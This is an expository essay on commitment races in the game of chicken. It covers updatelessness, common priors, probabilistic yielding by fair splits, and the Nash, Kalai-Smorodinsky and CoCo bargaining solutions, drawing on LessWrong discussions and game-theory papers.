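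A LessWrong commenter suggested that a driver could wear a blindfold to counter an opponent who throws out their steering wheel. If A can't see B's car, B has no reason to throw out its wheel, and if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to. But each must still choose Dare or Swerve, so they are playing simultaneous chicken again, like two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands.

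Anthony DiGiovanni, who made that argument about updateless agents, doubts that agents could easily reach even that point. An agent would have to act on its old prior under pressure, even though updating on new information has served it well in almost every other decision. It would also have to convince the other player that it will do so. If B thinks that A will abandon its policy when it sees B's car coming, B will Dare, and A's updatelessness will cause a crash.

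### Yudkowsky's reply to Soto

Yudkowsky objected that Soto had made updateless agents sound afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent can learn anything, because learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. Information could hurt such an agent only if someone else punished it for knowing something, and the punisher would be worse off for doing so.

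Soto agreed with the correction and said that he had exaggerated the fear for lay readers. An updateless A can read B's source code and still Dare. A has to decide in advance whether its move will depend on what it reads, and Soto argued that no rule gives the right answer for every prior. An agent that expects most opponents to adapt will choose not to respond to what it reads, while one that expects many stubborn opponents will choose to respond. Two agents can therefore both be updateless in Yudkowsky's sense and still adopt policies that lead to a crash.

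Soto seems to be right about chicken. Yudkowsky's account explains why the two agents with 2% priors don't need to avoid seeing each other's commitments. Each will Dare even after watching the other commit to Dare, because responding looked like a bad policy from the start.

Another participant in the discussion proposed a fixed rule: an agent should respond to what it calculates but treat observations updatelessly. Thinking would then never be dangerous, so agents would have no reason to stop early. Soto answered that the rule would help if everyone else followed it too. If B doesn't, A may calculate from B's source code that B will Dare. The rule then makes A respond by Swerving, and B benefits from having been easy to predict. The participant accepted that the rule would sometimes lose value but thought it was still worth following. An agent that follows it no longer refuses to give in,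 at least to opponents it can prove will Dare.

### A common prior

The agents with 2% priors crash because each gives the other a 2% chance of Daring when the other is certain to Dare. They could not make this mistake if they shared a common prior (one set of probabilities for both players' moves) and each knew that the other was reasoning from it. A would know that B puts A's chance of Daring at 2% and would conclude that B will Dare, so A could no longer put B's chance of Daring at 2%.

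Suppose the common prior gives each player the same chance of Daring, independently of the other. If that chance is below 4.8%, both players will certainly Dare, and if it is above 4.8%, both will certainly Swerve. Either result contradicts the prior. The only consistent value is 4.8%, the mixed equilibrium, in which the players still sometimes crash and neither is more of a threatener than the other.

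A common prior can assign the players different roles. If both are sure that A will Dare and B will Swerve, both turn out to be right, and they never crash. But the opposite prior is just as consistent, so B might reasonably ask why it should take as given that B is the one who yields.

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, considers a practical setting in which people could choose the prior. The players are AI developers, and each chooses which agent to deploy. Ideally, the deployed agents would produce the best outcome by some agreed measure of welfare, and no developer would gain by switching to a different design. In chicken, more than one pair of designs can meet these conditions. If the measure is the sum of the two payoffs, the outcome where only A Dares and the outcome where only B Dares both score 4. Developer A may build an agent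 suited to the first outcome, and developer B an agent suited to the second. Both agents then Dare, even though each design belongs to a pair that meets both conditions.

The developers could avoid this by agreeing on a prior before deployment. But they would then be negotiating over which agent gets 5 and which gets −1, and either developer could hold out for 5. If they settle it by tossing a coin, the coin assigns the roles and the prior only records the result. They would also have to talk before either deploys, and a commitment race gives each of them a reason not to.

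### Convergence among very capable reasoners

Perhaps sufficiently intelligent agents would reach the same beliefs without any agreement. Yudkowsky's optimism rests partly on a comparison with the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew everything relevant about each other would have to defect, so he looked for a theory that let them cooperate. He recommends the same doubt about the claim that such agents would get stuck in commitment races. He has also said he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he doesn't know how to derive one from first principles. Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory.

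DiGiovanni raises two difficulties with relying on convergence. First, agents may face important bargaining decisions long before they become ideal reasoners, especially if they are racing to commit. Second, there may be no single best way of bargaining for them to converge on. How well a method works depends on the opponents an agent faces, and different agents may have met, or may expect to meet, different opponents.

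The agents with 2% priors show how this could happen without faulty reasoning. Suppose A and B have spent their lives in separate populations, in each of which 2% of opponents Dare. Each has learned from long experience that Daring yields 2.9 on average, and each is correct about the opponents it has met. More experience in their own populations would have made both more confident. When they meet, both Dare and they crash.

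The evidence may also fail to distinguish between important hypotheses about an opponent. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* suggests this as one reason agents could hold mistaken beliefs about each other, such as thinking that a serious nuclear threat is a bluff. A model is unidentifiable if the data can't distinguish it from other models. In chicken, suppose B has Dared in fifty games and all fifty opponents Swerved. B may be an agent that always Dares, or one that Dares only when it expects the other to Swerve. Both would have produced the same record. A should Swerve against the first, but can safely Dare against the second if the second can tell that A will.

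Soto gives a more general reason for doubt. Some tasks have a fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, and a sufficiently intelligent machine will manage them. Beating a copy of yourself doesn't get easier as you improve, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks avoiding conflict may be more like the second kind of task, since smarter agents will find better ways to coordinate but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. He thinks it is less than 50% likely that most superintelligent agents would coordinate easily without special preparation.

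Selection might lead agents to coordinate even if reasoning doesn't. Soto compares committing to an aggressive policy with a gambler who stakes everything on bets that are favourable on average. If 2% of opponents Dare and a crash is fatal, an agent that always Dares has about an even chance of surviving 34 games. Agents that respond to what they see would survive longer, though they might lose most of their resources to bullies. Soto leaves open which effect would be stronger. If aggressive agents did die out, crashes would become rarer, and the survivors would have more reason to Dare because fewer of their opponents would.

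Even if the two agents' beliefs converged fully, that would not identify the threatener. Agents that reason identically from identical beliefs are in the same position as exact copies. They may well avoid a crash, but they cannot apply a policy of refusing extortion without some way to treat the two players differently, and convergence removes the differences between them.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

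A prior can also go wrong by giving no probability to some kinds of opponent, because an agent that commits early may not have thought of them all. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) examines what an updateless agent should do when it later thinks of one it had missed.

Their example is a game of chicken between Alice and a predictor, in which the predictor moves first and Alice sees its move. A "normal" predictor foresees Alice's policy perfectly and makes the best reply to it. A "crazy" predictor always Dares. If Alice's policy is to Dare whatever she sees, the normal predictor Swerves and the crazy one crashes into her. If her policy is to Swerve when the predictor Dares, both kinds Dare. With the payoffs that Macé and colleagues use, Alice should always Dare if she thinks the chance that the predictor is crazy is below 10%. With the standard payoffs, the same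 calculation as before gives a threshold of 5.7%.

Suppose first that Alice has always thought that 3% of predictors are crazy. Her best policy is to Dare, which has an expected payoff of 5 − 105 × 0.03 = 1.85. One day she sees the predictor Dare. A normal predictor would have Swerved, so she knows this one is crazy. She Dares anyway and gets −100, like the functional agent who refuses to pay after receiving a blackmail letter sent by mistake.

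Now suppose she had never thought of crazy predictors. She expected every predictor to Swerve, and when one Dares, it occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy. Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways to continue:

- A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its policy. Alice Dares.
- An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, if it had known of the possibility then, and follows the policy that would have been best by that prior.

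An open-minded Alice might decide that she should have given the two kinds of predictor equal chances, a choice that Macé and colleagues offer as an unrealistic illustration. Daring would then have been worth −47.5 and Swerving −1, so she Swerves. If she decides that the right figure was 3%, she Dares and crashes just as the closed-minded agent does. The outcome depends on how she fills the gap in her prior, and two open-minded agents could fill it differently. Macé and colleagues mention principles for filling it, such as giving more weight to simpler hypotheses, but leave the choice open.

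Open-mindedness also lets the normal predictor exploit Alice. If it foresees that seeing a Dare will make her think of crazy predictors and give them a high probability, it can Dare to make her Swerve. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 5. Macé and colleagues show that in general no policy can both be best by the revised prior and rule out this kind of exploitation. They prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior and accept that others will sometimes exploit it. Against a crazy predictor, a closed-minded Alice loses 100 instead of 1.

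They also note that an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded, for example because others find a fixed policy easier to simulate. An agent that does this to influence others is back in a commitment race, and it will want to commit before it thinks of anything that might change its mind.

In Alice's example, the two sides have different roles from the start, since only one of them can predict the other. Now suppose A and B play symmetric chicken, both start with 2% priors, and neither has thought of opponents who Dare regardless. If both think of such opponents before the game and raise their estimates above the threshold, both Swerve and get 0. If neither does, they crash. If only A does, A Swerves and gets −1, while B, who thought less, gets 5.

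## Yielding with a probability set by a fair split

A player who meets a committed Darer can also choose at random, yielding most of the time and Daring just often enough that the opponent gains nothing by committing to Dare. To set the probability, the player needs an idea of a fair split, the division of the gains that they regard as just and use to judge demands. Yudkowsky proposed this rule for a game where it is clear who makes the offer, and Mikhail Samin later applied it to chicken.

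### Ten dollars to divide

In the ultimatum game, two people play once to divide $10 from an experimenter. One person, the proposer, suggests a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Under causal decision theory, the responder should accept even $1, because by then the alternative is nothing. A proposer who expects this will offer $1.

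In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky suggests that a responder who thinks $5 each is fair should always accept $5 or more, and accept a smaller offer just rarely enough that the proposer would have done better to offer $5. He points out that if everybody instead refused any offer below what they thought was fair, two people whose ideas of fairness differed by one cent could both get nothing.

A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if the responder accepts. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer averages 6*p*, which is less than 5 as long as *p* is below 5/6. The limits for other offers follow in the same way:

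| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability below | Responder averages just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 (83%) | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7 (71%) | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8 (63%) | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 (56%) | $0.56 |

A responder who always refused these offers would get nothing from them. A simpler rule is to accept each share with a probability equal to the share. This also makes an even split the proposer's best offer, but the responder would accept $4 only 40% of the time. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts low offers about as often as possible without rewarding the proposer for making them, so both players lose fairly little when they honestly disagree about what is fair.

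People refuse low offers more often than this. In experiments that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. He thinks refusing more often may make sense if some responders are pushovers. Suppose most responders accept 70% of $3 offers, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, but pushovers accept 90%, which earns $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a pushover and the proposer can't tell which, offering $3 earns more on average than offering $5. The other responders then have to refuse more low offers to keep them unprofitable.

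### A committed Darer

Samin takes the fair split in chicken to be 2 each, the average that the players get by tossing a coin to decide who Dares. Suppose B commits to Dare instead. If A Swerves with probability *p*, B averages

5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 105*p* − 100

This is less than 2 if *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. Samin rounds this threshold to 97%, which gives B an average of 1.85, so B would have done better to toss the coin. The rest of the arithmetic for chicken extends Samin's example and is not his.

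A averages −1 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = −3.97. This is much better than the −100 from always Daring against B, but about 3 worse than the −1 from always giving way. A accepts this extra loss to make B's commitment unprofitable.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how many opponents would Dare regardless. Suppose a fraction *f* would, while the rest make their best reply to A's policy:

- If A always Swerves, everybody Dares, and A gets −1.
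- If A yields 97% of the time to a Darer, the opponents who adapt agree to the coin toss. A averages 2(1 − *f*) − 3.97*f* = 2 − 5.97*f*.
- If A never yields to a Darer except after a coin toss, A averages 2(1 − *f*) − 100*f* = 2 − 102*f*.

Never yielding is better than always Swerving only if fewer than 3% of opponents would Dare whatever the policy. Yielding 97% of the time is better than always Swerving as long as fewer than about half of opponents are like this.

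A worse crash would make A yield more often without changing A's average much. If each player lost 1,000 in a crash, A could yield up to 99.7% of the time and would still average about −4. The risk of a crash only has to lower B's average by 3 points, from 5 to the fair 2, and in symmetric chicken it lowers A's average by about as much.

One-sided extortion is different because the threatener loses little from the threat. In the extortion game, the demand is unprofitable only if the target complies less than a third of the time. If the threatener makes the demand anyway, the target's average payoff is about −37, compared with −10 if she always complied.

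A player also has to know the other's payoffs. If B would lose only 10 in a crash instead of 100, A would have to yield less than 80% of the time. Samin advises a player who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in at all. Two drivers who know nothing about each other's payoffs, and who each regard the other as the threatener, would crash if they followed this advice.

The rule requires A to crash if the lottery comes out that way. A must then choose between −1 and −100, just like somebody holding a blackmail letter, and B must believe that A won't back out. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a real lottery of this kind in a workplace. The author, who runs a risk analytics team, told a manager the probability of staying after each possible performance rating: 100% for the best, 90% for average, 70% for below average and 50% if placed on an improvement plan. The rating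 was average, and the author rolled a ten-sided die, got a 6 and stayed. The manager did not see the roll. The author had offered a way to verify it, but the company thought that unnecessary.

### If both drivers follow the rule

In symmetric chicken, each driver can regard the other as the one making a demand. Both then follow the rule, and each Swerves 97% of the time:

| Outcome | Probability | Payoffs (A, B) |
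|---|---|---|
| Both Swerve | 94.09% | 0, 0 |
| A Dares, B Swerves | 2.91% | 5, −1 |
| A Swerves, B Dares | 2.91% | −1, 5 |
| Crash | 0.09% | −100, −100 |

Each player averages about 0.03, instead of the 2 that both consider fair. They rarely crash, but they miss almost all of the gain from taking turns.

They also have a reason to abandon the rule. Against somebody who Dares 3% of the time, a player averages 1.85 by Daring and −0.03 by Swerving. Samin chose a 97% chance of Swerving so that committing to Dare would average less than a fair coin toss, which averages 2. But Daring is still much better than Swerving, so the rule doesn't deter a player from Daring when there is no coin toss to go back to.

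Without the coin, the players can remove each other's reason to Dare only by returning to the mixed equilibrium, where their average payoff is −0.05. Probabilistic yielding therefore improves on ordinary chicken only when a fair agreement is available and the players know how to reach it.

The drivers could keep the lottery for opponents who have turned down a coin toss. But then they have to agree on which coin.

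### Two ideas of fairness

Suppose A thinks it would be fair for A to Dare 60% of the time and B to Dare 40% of the time, perhaps because A is in more of a hurry. A would average 2.6 and B 1.4. B thinks that 2 each is fair. If A proposes the 60:40 lottery, B should accept just rarely enough that A averages less than 2. How often that is depends on what happens if B refuses:

| What follows a refusal | A then gets | B accepts with probability below |
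|---|---|---|
| Crash | −100 | 99.4% |
| A Swerves, B Dares | −1 | 83% |
| Both Swerve | 0 | 77% |
| A Dares, B Swerves | 5 | No probability is low enough |

To use the rule, B needs a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. In the ultimatum game, the experimenter has already set this at nothing for both players. But if the players in chicken fail to agree on a lottery, they are still driving towards each other, and any of the four outcomes can happen.

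Mistakes about the disagreement point can lead to large losses. If B expects refusal to lead to a crash and accepts 99.4% of the time, but both drivers would actually have Swerved, A averages about 2.58 and gains from making the demand. If B expects both to Swerve after a refusal and accepts only 77% of the time, but refusal leads to a crash, A averages about −21 and B about −22.

A refusal also has to be final. A proposer in the ultimatum game who could try again might offer $1 first and $5 if the responder refused. If the responder applies the rule separately to each offer, the proposer gets $9 about 56% of the time and $5 otherwise, averaging about $7.20. The responder could announce that they will never reconsider after a refusal, but they would then lose good deals when the other side had learned something new. In chicken, a crash ends the talks, but the drivers can make several proposals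 before then.

### Who runs the lottery

Even if A and B agree that 2 each is fair and that refusal means a crash, one of them has to count as making the demand. The other then runs the 97% lottery:

| Who counts as making the demand | A averages | B averages |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.85 | −3.97 |
| B only | −3.97 | 1.85 |
| Both, so each runs the lottery | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Each says the other must run it, and both Dare | −100 | −100 |

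Under a strict refusal policy, each player would like to be the victim, since that justifies holding firm, but here the victim does worse. Once the coin toss has fallen through, A gains almost 6 by being the one who makes the demand and leaving B to decide by lottery whether to yield. B has the same incentive, and if both make the demand, they crash.

The order of moves doesn't settle who is making the demand, even in the ultimatum game. If a responder will reject anything below $9, Yudkowsky says the proposer should treat the responder as the one making an unfair demand, and offer $9 with a probability of at most 55%. He would apply this to a robot that somebody designed to insist on $9, but not to a field that yields a disappointing amount of grain, so applying the rule still requires telling threats from boulders.

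The responder's refusal of a low offer can look like a threat too. Suppose the proposer wants more money and plans to offer $1, and the responder warns that a low offer may leave them both with nothing. Refusing costs the responder $1 and is worthwhile only because the warning might change the offer, so it counts as a threat under the certain-failure test. A proposer who never gave in to threats would offer the $1 anyway. If the responder refuses only some of the time, less money is lost on average, but the warning is still meant to change the offer.

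Only the idea of fairness distinguishes a responder defending a fair share from a proposer trying to take more than that, since a responder can use the same kind of refusal to get $9. Yudkowsky expects a responder who follows an updateless version of logical decision theory to do this against a proposer who just makes the best reply to the responder's policy. He suggests fairness for the harder case where both players can reason this way, and notes that nobody has derived a solution to that case from a formal theory.

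### Concessions that cost both sides

The lottery developed from a gentler proposal, in which two players who disagree about fairness settle for a deal that both consider slightly worse than fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, illustrates it with four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. He considers 12 each fair. If he accepted a deal that gave him 9 and the other player 14, other players who could read his source code would offer him nothing better.

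Suppose the other player honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. If Yudkowsky accepted that split, he would reward people for adjusting their beliefs about fairness in their own favour. If he refused outright, both would get 8. But he can safely accept (10, 11), because the other player gets less than the 12 they would have had under Yudkowsky's idea of fairness. The other player can likewise accept it, because Yudkowsky gets 10 instead of the 11 they thought he deserved.

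Each player prepares a list of such deals in advance. In Yudkowsky's example, the list starts with the deal the player considers fair, such as (100, 100), and continues with (98, 99), (96, 98) and so on. Every step is worse for both players, but the two lists should meet unless the players' ideas of fairness are far apart. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises the scheme by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

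In a comment on the 2013 post, Armstrong suggested giving each player what the *other* considers fair for them, which would be (11, 12) here. This wastes less, but another commenter objected that neither player would then lose anything by lowering the other's payoff, so a slightly spiteful player would do it. In Yudkowsky's version, a player who lowers the other's payoff also lowers their own.

A third comment proposed a policy similar to the later lottery. The commenter would accept (11, 13) 80% of the time and otherwise let both players fall back to 8. The other player then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as under the split the commenter considers fair. Someone replied that this is exploitable, because the other player loses nothing by insisting on the unfair deal. Accepting slightly less than 80% of the time fixes this.

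The stepwise scheme can avoid a crash in the 60:40 dispute. Suppose A Dares alone 45% of the time, B Dares alone 35% of the time, and both Swerve in the remaining 20%. A averages 1.9, less than the 2 that B considers fair for A. B averages 1.3, less than the 1.4 that A considers fair for B. Each can therefore accept without rewarding the other for its idea of fairness. B also does better than under the lottery that risks a crash, where it averages about 0.8.

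But Yudkowsky's players fall back on the game's equilibrium if their lists share no outcome, which in his Prisoner's Dilemma means both defect. Chicken has three equilibria, worth (5, −1), (−1, 5) and about (−0.05, −0.05), and A would prefer to fall back on the first. The players must therefore also agree on what happens if bargaining fails before they can discuss what is fair.

### Opponents who do not respond

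In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni examines the policy of demanding a fair share and refusing unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that this solves the problem only if nearly everybody adopts the policy, or if other agents choose their policies in response to yours. He doubts that either condition holds, since a player who ignores the other's commitment when setting their own probability of yielding can't count on the other to respond to that probability.

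This objection is quite serious with the standard payoffs, because B loses so little by Daring. When A yields 97% of the time, B averages 1.85 by Daring and 2 by tossing the coin. If B mistakenly thinks A will yield 98% of the time, Daring appears to be worth 2.9, and B commits to it. A could leave more room for error by yielding only 90% of the time, which would reduce B's average from Daring to −5.5, but A would then average −10.9 against opponents who Dare anyway.

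DiGiovanni also doubts that everybody would join the stepwise scheme. He imagines two AI systems with different values, called "Friendly" and "Clippy". Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down without the scheme, and doesn't think a conflict would be very bad. Clippy therefore opts out, because if it joined, Friendly would know that they would avoid the worst conflict and would have less to fear from making a larger demand.

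Friendly could promise to demand no more if Clippy joins than if it stays out. Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which DiGiovanni thinks may be harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay replied that agents have other reasons to avoid demanding too much. An agent may read its opponent's source code and see that the opponent will refuse, or it may expect most of the agents it meets to accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities were important, but said the first argument "can just be turned on its head" by an agent that commits to a high demand and expects others to read *its* code. On the second, an agent may also expect some opponents to have committed to high demands, which makes insisting on fairness with everyone risky.

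The same commenter asked why people shouldn't leave such problems to future AI systems, which would presumably be better at solving them. DiGiovanni answered that skill at other problems doesn't guarantee skill at this one, and that developers might build a bad bargaining policy into early systems before anyone noticed the mistake.

Yudkowsky is much less worried. In a comment on *The Commitment Races problem*, he wrote that such races occur only between agents that in some sense "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who appears to have committed. He would answer an unfair demand with the lottery from the ultimatum game. Committing earlier doesn't help the other side, because his probability of yielding doesn't depend on when they committed. He also doesn't want to punish them further.

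Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle such cases well. He was concerned about the bullies and cowards in his post, and was not confident that people would avoid building AI systems like them. DiGiovanni thought Yudkowsky's answer was inadequate even for more sophisticated agents. An agent that is not stupid may still commit to an unfair demand because it expects to gain on average, and may refuse to reconsider for fear of losing bargaining power.

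In the same discussion, Kokotajlo distinguished being exploited from being harmed, and in chicken a player can be harmed without being exploited. Against a player who yields 97% of the time, a committed Darer averages 1.85, less than the fair 2, but the player averages −3.97. The rule therefore protects a player from demands only if enough opponents notice that demands lower their own average and stop making them.

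One attempt to do without that assumption is *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, which argued that superintelligent agents could commit to a roughly fair demand before working out what the other would do. In April 2025, its author added that commitment races might remain a serious problem, because an agent might gain from adding an exception to its policy and yielding to anyone who committed before learning of the exception. The exception can't have caused those opponents to commit, so it seems to encourage nobody. In chicken, A would get −1 against them by always yielding, instead of −3.97. But a driver who commits to Dare without checking what A would do then gets 5, more than a driver who checks first and settles for a fair coin toss.

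## Bargaining solutions and their dependence on threats

Players may disagree about what is fair, so it would help if the fair split followed from the game itself. Economists have proposed several formulas, called bargaining solutions, that calculate a split from a game's payoffs. If both players accepted the same formula, its split could serve as the baseline. Holding out for your share under that formula would then not be a threat, but demanding more would be.

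### A symmetric answer to a symmetric game

The best-known formula comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Among the outcomes the two players could agree on, the Nash solution is the one where the product of their gains over the disagreement point is largest.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975. They find the most that each player could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. Their solution is the best outcome in which both players get the same fraction of their own maximum gain.

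In chicken with a shared coin, the best outcomes run from (5, −1) to (−1, 5), and the two payoffs add to 4. If both drivers Swerve when they fail to agree, the disagreement point is (0, 0). The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, then gives each driver 2. Each could gain at most 4, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives each of them 2. If failing to agree means a crash instead, both solutions still give (2, 2).

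In symmetric chicken, any bargaining solution that is efficient and treats the players alike selects the fair split, because swapping the players' names leaves the game unchanged. The same symmetry prevents a definition of extortion from singling out one player as the threatener.

A refuser can use this solution to identify who is making a threat. A driver who rejects the coin toss and Dares is demanding 5 when the solution gives each driver 2, so that driver is the threatener. If both drivers do this, both are threateners. But without a coin the drivers can't reach (2, 2), and the solution doesn't determine which of them should Swerve.

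The result also depends on a symmetric disagreement point. If everybody knows that A will Dare and B will Swerve when talks fail, the disagreement point is (5, −1). No outcome is better for both players, so both solutions select that same point. Nash assumed that the players had equal bargaining skill, which sets aside the possibility that one is better at looking stubborn.

### Two definitions of bullying

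The two solutions can differ in a less symmetric game. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the best available outcomes lie on a straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 5), with A's payoff first. If A gets *x*, B gets 10 − *x*/2.

- **Nash:** The product *x*(10 − *x*/2) keeps rising until *x* reaches 10, the most A can get. The solution is (10, 5).
- **Kalai-Smorodinsky:** Each player could gain at most 10, so their gains must be equal. Setting *x* = 10 − *x*/2 gives about (6.7, 6.7).

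Each side can appeal to a reasonable principle. If the line had run from (0, 10) to (10, 0), the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would both have given (5, 5). The actual line offers B more for almost any payoff to A, yet the Nash solution leaves B on 5 and gives A all of the improvement. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to the Nash solution because, with some other frontiers, B gets less when B's options improve.

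A defender of Nash can reply that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can change when outcomes nobody would have chosen are removed. Suppose B can no longer get more than 7. The split of 6.7 each is still available, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (8.3, 5.8) because B's maximum gain has fallen. The Nash solution does not change. It is debatable whether this counts in Nash's favour, since B might have used the lost outcomes as bargaining chips.

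Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that disagree in this way and go to war over what counts as bullying. One regards asking for more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the limit.

In the example above, suppose A uses the Nash standard and B uses Kalai-Smorodinsky. A asks for 10 and B asks for 6.7, but B can get only 5 if A gets 10. B thinks A is asking for 3.3 too much, and A thinks B is asking for 1.7 too much. Each then punishes the other for bullying, although neither asked for more than a respectable bargaining solution would give them.

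If A and B had adopted each other's standards, A would have asked for 6.7 and B for 5, leaving a little over. But an agent that expects to be in A's position has a reason to prefer the Nash solution, and one that expects to be in B's has a reason to prefer Kalai-Smorodinsky, so they are more likely to hold the pair of standards that clash.

### Playing for relative advantage

Both solutions need a disagreement point, and the rules of chicken don't specify one. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to games where the players choose their own threats. Each player first says what they will do if the two fail to agree, and these threats determine the disagreement point. The players then use Nash's original solution to settle the deal, so each chooses the threat that will improve their share.

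Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, showed that this becomes much simpler if the players can pay each other and measure their payoffs in money. Several rival theories then give the same answer, which they call the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. Find the outcome with the highest joint total, and give each player half of that total.
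2. For each outcome, take half the difference between A's payoff and B's. Imagine a game in which A tries to make this number as high as possible and B tries to make it as low as possible. Such a game has a definite value, which each player can guarantee whatever the other does.
3. Add that value to A's half and subtract it from B's.

The players carry out the outcome chosen in the first step, and one pays the other to reach the right division. The game for relative advantage is hypothetical.

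Kalai and Kalai's example has two hot-dog vendors. The beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80, and vendors in the same place share the customers equally. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. Their combined earnings are highest, at $680, if the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport. In the game for relative advantage, both go to the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second $100. The CoCo value gives each vendor half of the $680, plus or minus half of the $200 difference, so the first gets $340 + $100 = $440 and the second gets $340 − $100 = $240. To reach this split, the first vendor pays the second $160 of the $600 it earns at the beach.

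The threat to go to the beach is quite innocent here, since each vendor would earn more there whatever the other did. Chicken is different, as one can see by applying the formula to the standard payoffs. (This calculation and those that follow for chicken are not from Kalai and Kalai.) The highest joint total is 4, so each driver starts with 2. The game for relative advantage is:

| Half of A's payoff minus B's | B Dares | B Swerves |
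|---|---|---|
| **A Dares** | 0 | 3 |
| **A Swerves** | −3 | 0 |

In the zero-sum game over the difference between the drivers' payoffs, each driver does better by Daring whatever the other does. The value of that game is 0, so the CoCo value of chicken is (2, 2). One driver Dares and pays the other 3. This is the same split as the coin toss, but it depends on both drivers making threats to crash that neither would want to carry out.

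### When a crash hurts one driver slightly more

Now suppose a crash gives A −106 and B −100, with everything else unchanged. The top left number in the table becomes (−106 + 100)/2 = −3. B can hold the number to −3 or lower by Daring, and A can keep it from going below −3 by Daring too. The value of the game for relative advantage is therefore −3, and the CoCo value moves from (2, 2) to (−1, 5).

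A crash now gives A −106 and B −100. Agreeing on the best outcome instead raises the total by 210, and splitting that gain equally gives A −1 and B 5. B's threat to crash counts for more than A's because B would lose less by crashing, and this difference of 6 is enough to give B everything that a lone Darer gets.

Each extra point that A loses in a crash, compared with B, moves half a point from A to B, until the difference reaches 6. Beyond that, A would Swerve in the game for relative advantage, and the division stays at (−1, 5). Only the difference matters, so crash losses of 1,000,006 for A and 1,000,000 for B would shift the division as far as losses of 106 and 100.

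Even if the drivers can't pay each other and have only a shared coin, the Nash solution is also (−1, 5) when the disagreement point is the crash. The product of the gains there is 105 × 105 = 11,025, compared with 108 × 102 = 11,016 at (2, 2). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays close to (2, 2). A could gain at most 111 and B at most 105, and the solution gives each the same fraction of that maximum, which results in payoffs of about (1.92, 2.08).

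The war Kokotajlo describes can therefore occur in chicken itself. If B uses the Nash solution and A uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B asks for 5 and A asks for 1.92, but only 4 is available.

Under the Nash or CoCo baseline, A is entitled to only −1, so A is now the bully if A asks for a fair coin toss. B may Dare every time and call it a refusal to give in. It is hard to believe, at least for someone worried about extortion, that a driver should have to yield because they are slightly more fragile.

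### Threats that exist because they pay

In the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor objects that under the CoCo value, B names the crash as its fallback only because it knows that A will bargain from there and split the gain equally. B would not ordinarily crash to hurt A, and if negotiations sometimes failed, B would start to wish it had chosen a different fallback.

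The CoCo value also rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. Suppose one player acquires a weapon that costs nothing to use, and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid it. The owner can then collect $500 for not using it, and the weapon affects every later negotiation even if it is never fired.

Kalai and Kalai derive the CoCo value from five conditions. Diffractor traces the problem to the condition that an extra option should never lower a player's value. Chicken seems to be a counterexample. If A's car was built without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will Swerve and A will do well. Adding a steering wheel gives A the option to Swerve, and the opponent can then start to demand that A sometimes does.

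A can only Dare in this case, so the top row of the table above gives the CoCo value. B still minimises A's relative advantage by Daring, which brings it to 0, so the division is (2, 2). B gets 2 by threatening to drive into a car that can't turn, even though doing so would leave B 99 worse off than swerving.

One advantage of the CoCo value is that a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel before the talks, so the drivers have no reason to enter a commitment race. This advantage comes from the condition that Diffractor wants to give up.

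Diffractor instead suggests a fallback that both players would be willing to carry out. They could use a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends a move to each player and neither gains by ignoring it if the other obeys. They would then split any gains beyond this fallback equally.

A guaranteed crash is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver who expects the other to Dare would rather Swerve. The rule therefore excludes B's threat. But it allows "A Dares and B Swerves", the reverse, and any coin toss between them. Each of these already gives the maximum total payoff of 4, so there are no gains to split. A fallback of (5, −1) therefore produces a final division of (5, −1), and the drivers' whole dispute becomes about which fallback to use. Diffractor acknowledges that there are usually many possible fallbacks and leaves open how to choose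 a fair one.

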